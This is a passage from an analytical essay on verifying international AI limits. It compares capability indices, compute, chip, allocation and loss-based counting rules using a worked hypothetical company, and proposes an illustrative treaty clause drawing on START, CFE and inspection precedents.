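C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. If α is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so those two scores imply that the models' capabilities differ by three units. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

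According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, and Anthropic used it to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. Letting models take different tests is convenient for research, but in a treaty it would let a developer choose the tests on which its model did worst.

The scores are also imprecise. The data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, nobody could say whether that model had crossed it. The range is almost seven points wide, which is about five months of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Epoch estimates for the best models.

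The scale can change. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150 because it redefined the units. A treaty would have to fix the units, the list of benchmarks and the fitting method. But models would eventually reach the top scores on a fixed list of benchmarks, and adding new ones would change the fit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are already getting harder to measure.

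Lewis's more basic objection to all these numbers is that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. The Celsius scale does, because a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on it. The steps in Epoch's index depend on the curve chosen for σ, and other curves can fit the results equally well. Lewis likens prediction error to human reaction time, which is somewhat related to intelligence but not proportional to it. METR's time horizon is based on how long people need for the tasks a model can complete. Treating its steps as equal gives the odd result that Claude Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance over Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 was over everything before it.

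Whether equal steps on a scale represent equal gains in capability matters less for a single limit than for claims about speed. To enforce a limit, the parties only need a measure that ranks models correctly, so that those beyond the limit are more capable than those short of it. An index based on finished models can usually do this. Loss can do so for models trained in similar ways, but it fails when their reinforcement learning differs, as GPT-4.5 and o3 show. METR's factor of seven and Ivanov's estimate that a cap would halve progress can be taken literally as statements about capability only if equal steps represent equal gains.

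Pachocki's successive limits need them too, because developers would have to decide how far apart to set the limits. The first breakthroughs in mathematics came during the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, but nobody can infer from that what a further fall of 0.06 will bring. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

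## Drafting a counting rule for an AI limit: one example under four rules

A developer can comply with one AI limit and break another with the same model. A hypothetical company has 400,000 H100-equivalents. It trains a model on 200,000 of them for 90 days, then uses them to serve customers for the rest of the year. All year, another 30,000 run experiments on better methods and the remaining 170,000 serve customers. The finished model has a log-perplexity, or average error in predicting unseen text, of 0.69.

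Like the company, these four possible limits are invented: 10^27 FLOP for any one model, 500,000 H100-equivalents for any one developer, 20% of computing power for capabilities work, and a log-perplexity no lower than 0.70.

### Four counts of the same company

If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and averages 40% of it, the training compute is

200,000 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

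That is below the limit, but the 40% utilisation figure comes from the company's own records. If the rule assumed 100%, much as START I assigned each missile type a number of warheads, the same run would count as 1.56 × 10^27 FLOP and exceed the limit.

The company is also under the limit if the parties convert its chips to H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed. But if all its chips were Nvidia Rubins, the 400,000 H100-equivalents would be about 99,000 chips. Those same chips would count as 876,000 H100-equivalents by total processing performance, the unit used in American export controls.

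Under the allocation rule, the result depends on the period measured. During the training run, capabilities work takes 230,000 of the 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 57.5%. Over the whole year it takes 19.8%. The company would therefore break a 20% limit applied to every two-week report but comply with one applied to the yearly average. The model's log-perplexity is just below the lowest value allowed, so it breaks that limit, because a lower figure means a more capable predictor.

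A year later, the company trains a second model that matches the first with a sixth of the computation, or 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The training takes only 33,333 H100-equivalents for 90 days. If the saving came from better pretraining, the second model could also have a log-perplexity of 0.69. If it came from better reinforcement learning, the company could have started from a weaker predictor, with a log-perplexity of, say, 0.74.

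| Rule | Limit | First model | Second model, equally capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, measured | 10^27 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^26, complies | 1.0 × 10^26, complies |
| Training compute, full utilisation assumed | 10^27 FLOP | 1.56 × 10^27, breaks limit | 2.6 × 10^26, complies |
| Chips, by 16-bit speed | 500,000 | 400,000, complies | 400,000, complies |
| Allocation, two-week report | 20% | 57.5%, breaks limit | 15.8%, complies |
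| Allocation, yearly average | 20% | 19.8%, complies | 9.6%, complies |
| Log-perplexity | No lower than 0.70 | 0.69, breaks limit | 0.69, breaks limit, or 0.74, complies |

The first model passes half of these counts and fails the rest. The second model is just as capable, but only the limit on loss could prohibit it, and only if the company had saved computation in pretraining.

The second model is also barely above the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 applies. At 38% utilisation instead of 40%, it would count as 9.9 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that relying only on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*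 (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would easily cover the second model. But after two more sixfold gains, an equally capable model would need only 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and would fall below the threshold. Gains may also be faster for developers reproducing a capability that others already have. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a 60-fold yearly gain, at which rate the second model would need only about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A participant in the discussion thought that estimate too high, but found a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score reasonable, if perhaps slightly high.

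### An illustrative clause

The clause below is the author's illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It limits training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it uses the number of chips as evidence. The right-hand column lists the treaty technique behind each part.

| Text of the clause | Treaty technique |
|---|---|
| 1. No training run may exceed 10^27 FLOP. A run counts as the listed speed of every chip in the cluster, owned or rented, multiplied by the time from the start of the run to its end. The developer may prove a lower figure with records that inspectors can check. | A default value. START I assigned warheads to each missile type. It also counted every bomber of a type as a cruise-missile carrier unless the owner could show a difference. |
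| 2. An annex lists each type of chip and its speed. An unlisted type counts at its highest speed in any number format until the commission lists it. | A type list, like the CFE Treaty's protocol on existing types. |
| 3. Within 60 days, each developer shows inspectors one site of every design it uses, with the servers open, so that they can count the chips and recognise the equipment later. | Exhibition, as for missiles and bombers under the START treaties. |
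| 4. A chip leaves a party's count when inspectors have watched its destruction, or when another party has added it to its own count. Storing a chip or switching it off does not remove it. | Rules for elimination and conversion, like the CFE Treaty's procedures for destroying tanks. |
| 5. A technical commission reviews the listed speeds and the limit every six months. Unless it agrees on another figure, the limit is divided by 2.45 at each review. | A joint commission, like New START's, with a schedule added. |

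Under part 1, the company's first run would count as 1.56 × 10^27 FLOP unless the company proved a lower figure. The run stays within the limit at any utilisation up to 64%, so the company would only have to prove that its utilisation was no higher than that. It could keep the actual figure of 40% secret from competitors, who could otherwise tell how well it runs its chips.

The default also protects the other parties if records are missing or unreadable, because uncertainty raises the count. It would disadvantage developers that have poor records or cannot supply the proof without revealing secrets. A developer that preferred to reveal nothing could still train, but would have to finish the run within 57 days instead of 90.

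Part 4 is strict because of the dispute over converted American submarine tubes and bombers under New START, which gave Russia no right to reject a conversion. A company could return a stored chip to service in hours, so storage should not lower the count. The CFE Treaty did not count equipment awaiting export, and some countries used that gap. The second half of part 4 would close it by keeping an exported chip in the seller's count until the buyer's government had declared it.

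The schedule in part 5 divides the limit by the square root of six every six months. The limit would fall from 10^27 FLOP to 4.1 × 10^26 after six months and 1.7 × 10^26 after a year. The company's two equally capable models would then both comply if the company proved 40% utilisation, and both would break the limit if it proved nothing.

A deadlock in New START's commission left the rules as they were. Under the illustrative clause, a deadlock would tighten the limit, so a party that wanted to keep the limit unchanged would have to persuade the others. This default keeps the rule from going out of date, but the leading AI power might refuse to sign because of it.

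The factor of six may prove wrong. If methods improved twentyfold in a year, the new limit would be more than three times too loose. The commission could use outside estimates such as Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which tracks how much less computation models need for the same capability. It would have to measure progress on runs close to the limit, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a model design that saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A commission that measured progress on cheap small runs would lower the limit too slowly.

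### The four tests applied

| Rule | Do both sides get the same number? | Does it follow the danger? | Is it hard to game? | Does it survive new technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly. Inspectors can count chips and days, but utilisation comes from the developer's records. | Only among models trained with similar methods. | Moderately. A developer can distil a small model from a large one whose training does not count. | Only if the limit falls as methods improve. |
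| Chips | Yes at known sites, once the parties agree on a type list. | Weakly. The same chips can train a model or serve customers. | Yes for large sites. Small hidden sites and chips rented abroad are harder to find. | Partly. The parties can list new chips, but better methods get more from the old ones. |
| Allocation | No. Reviewers have to judge what each project is for. | Fairly well for the pace of research, but not for the capability already reached. | No. Companies can relabel projects or do research through customer accounts. | Partly. The categories can last, but a fixed percentage allows more research as a company grows. |
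| Loss | Yes, if both sides use the same secret text and measure error per byte. | Well for pretraining, but not for reinforcement learning. | No. A developer can worsen predictions with little harm to the model. | Partly. It registers better pretraining but not a shift to other methods. |

No rule passes all four tests. Counting chips is the easiest rule to agree on but the worst measure of danger, as counting launchers was in 1972. A treaty could combine the rules, using the chip count to check declared training compute and a test of the finished model to catch capable models trained with little compute. But each added measure would give the parties more to inspect and dispute.

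### Better methods and copied models

One objection to the comparison with weapons is that better methods make a data centre more powerful without any new chips. McCandlish expects progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. In the forum thread started by backslashN, another participant concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A had assumed. Plan A would make all advances in training methods public and monitor every cluster big enough to use them.

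A falling limit answers part of this objection, but it also leaves inspectors less time. At full speed, the company's 200,000 chips perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a day, so they would reach the original limit in 58 days and the new limit, a year later, in less than ten days. Monthly inspections could prevent a violation in the first year but not in the second. The IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium metal has the same weakness.

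Time matters more for AI because anyone with a finished model's parameters can copy them. A country that exceeds a warhead limit has to build or mount every extra warhead, and it can later remove them. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, considers the ease of replicating AI a serious difficulty for any non-proliferation treaty. A count of training compute includes the run that produced a model but not its copies. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, concludes that a system that finds a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in steps.

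This is a good reason to count early rather than rely on tests of finished models. It also means an AI treaty could not use the CFE Treaty's remedy for a surplus, which was to cut up the extra tanks.

### Chips with civilian uses

Almost every chip in the example serves ordinary customers for most of the year. Daley compares such a cluster with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and with a missile silo, which has one purpose and stays where it is. He puts AI between the two, because a large cluster is as visible as a factory but its use is harder to see.

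IAEA inspectors already account for plutonium in civilian industry, and McNamara suggests that governments could track chips in the same way. The comparison works for counting chips but not for checking how they were used. Inspectors can measure the enrichment of uranium, but a chip is physically the same after training a dangerous model as it was before.

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways of writing a rule for a technology that is still changing. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only if it came from projectiles, and at Ypres Germany released chlorine from canisters. The later ban on blinding lasers prohibits any laser designed to blind people permanently, whatever its power, and so far it has worked. Of the four rules for AI, the allocation rule is the closest to a rule about purpose, but unlike the laser ban,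 it would need thousands of judgements about unfinished research.

### Is counting the wrong approach altogether?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object more broadly that AI is not a class of weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, they call it a "category error" to apply arms control's "count-and-cap verification logic" to a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, with no change in anything an inspector could count. In their view, countries compete over chip-hours, model parameters, engineers and electricity, and "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". They disclose in a footnote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument from a conversation with one of them,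 and that they edited it.

The example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign is a strong argument against counting how people use a finished model, but a weaker one against counting how developers make it, because a frontier training run still needs many thousands of chips running for weeks in known kinds of building. The claim that nobody can inspect or cap any of the inputs is also hard to reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's own policy. They want strict export controls on hardware, cloud access and chips already sold, and the United States could not enforce those without knowing roughly how many chips there are and who uses them.

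They have better evidence that chips are difficult to trace in practice. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers said to contain restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. An inventory of the chips inside China would miss those rented abroad, so part 1 of the illustrative clause counts rented chips for the developer that uses them. This count would work only if cloud companies in other countries handed over their records.

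Dodge and Hochberg's other objection is political. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the treaty. They also argue that a common limit helps whoever is behind, and that the United States should deny its rivals chips instead of negotiating. They cite estimates that the West's control of key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten.

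No counting rule can overcome a refusal to accept limits. Daley agrees that if the leading side expected a lasting monopoly, it would have no reason to accept even monitoring. If neither side is sure of keeping its lead, he considers a weaker bargain plausible. Each side would declare its large training runs and open them to monitoring, but would not have to stop them. The company in the example could then train its first model lawfully, and a rival government would know about the model months before it was finished. Such a deal could work with a less accurate count, since a mistake would delay a warning rather than wrongly ban a model.

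Lamberth and Scharre offer some support for detailed rules between only two parties. They find that simple bans have generally had better compliance in wartime than rules with exceptions. The American and Soviet treaties were complicated, but they needed only two governments to agree and applied to building weapons in peacetime.

### How much uncertainty to accept

Nobody could verify an AI limit perfectly, and opponents can always describe another way to cheat. Daley replies that governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. If there were ten suspicious tremors in a year and one was a bomb, three random inspections would have a 30% chance of examining the right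 one, and seven would have a 70% chance. Seismologists could help estimate those odds, but governments had to decide which was good enough. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

In the AI example, the true figure could be 60% higher than the company's measured count and still be just within the limit. If a government demanded proof that the company's declaration was accurate to within 1%, the extra accuracy could not change the result. For a run declared at 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP, the same demand would be reasonable. A treaty could therefore require greater accuracy for runs closer to the limit.

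A more accurate count usually requires more access, and Daley thinks this can make agreement harder. Logs that confirm a training run's size may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The inspected side then restricts access, which increases doubt, and opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it also helps spies learn from the same data.

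Even companies that want outside scrutiny face this conflict. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish its loss figures because they would show competitors where it stood. Two rival governments would presumably redact more.

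Daley wants inspection systems to give inspectors the answer they need without exposing related secrets, and to let the inspected party check what inspectors collected and kept. Proving that utilisation is at most 64%, without revealing the exact figure, is a small example of the first aim. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secret information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work against a hostile state.

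### What the record of inspections can teach

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. The paper therefore proposes a new international inspectorate for AI, with continuous monitoring of chips and power, and visits when something looks wrong. An unusual pattern of computation would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful protector.

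The data show what negotiators chose but do not establish that those choices worked better. They are still useful for the illustrative clause, which would suit two parties as written but would need permanent inspectors if 20 countries joined.

Two of the three limits that Andersson Sundén and colleagues see in the comparison are civilian use and pay. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous and not just whether a substance is present. IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A shortage of inspectors with those engineers' skills would do little harm to a chip count, but it could make an allocation rule unworkable, because that rule depends on experts who can recognise disguised research.

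Their last limit is speed, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work. Two reviews a year, as in part 5, would roughly keep up if the commission's methods had already been tested. Scientists spent two decades designing and testing monitoring for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley suggests that agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists start testing AI monitoring now, before any treaty, in short cycles that show what each method can detect, what information it leaks and how soon it gives a warning.
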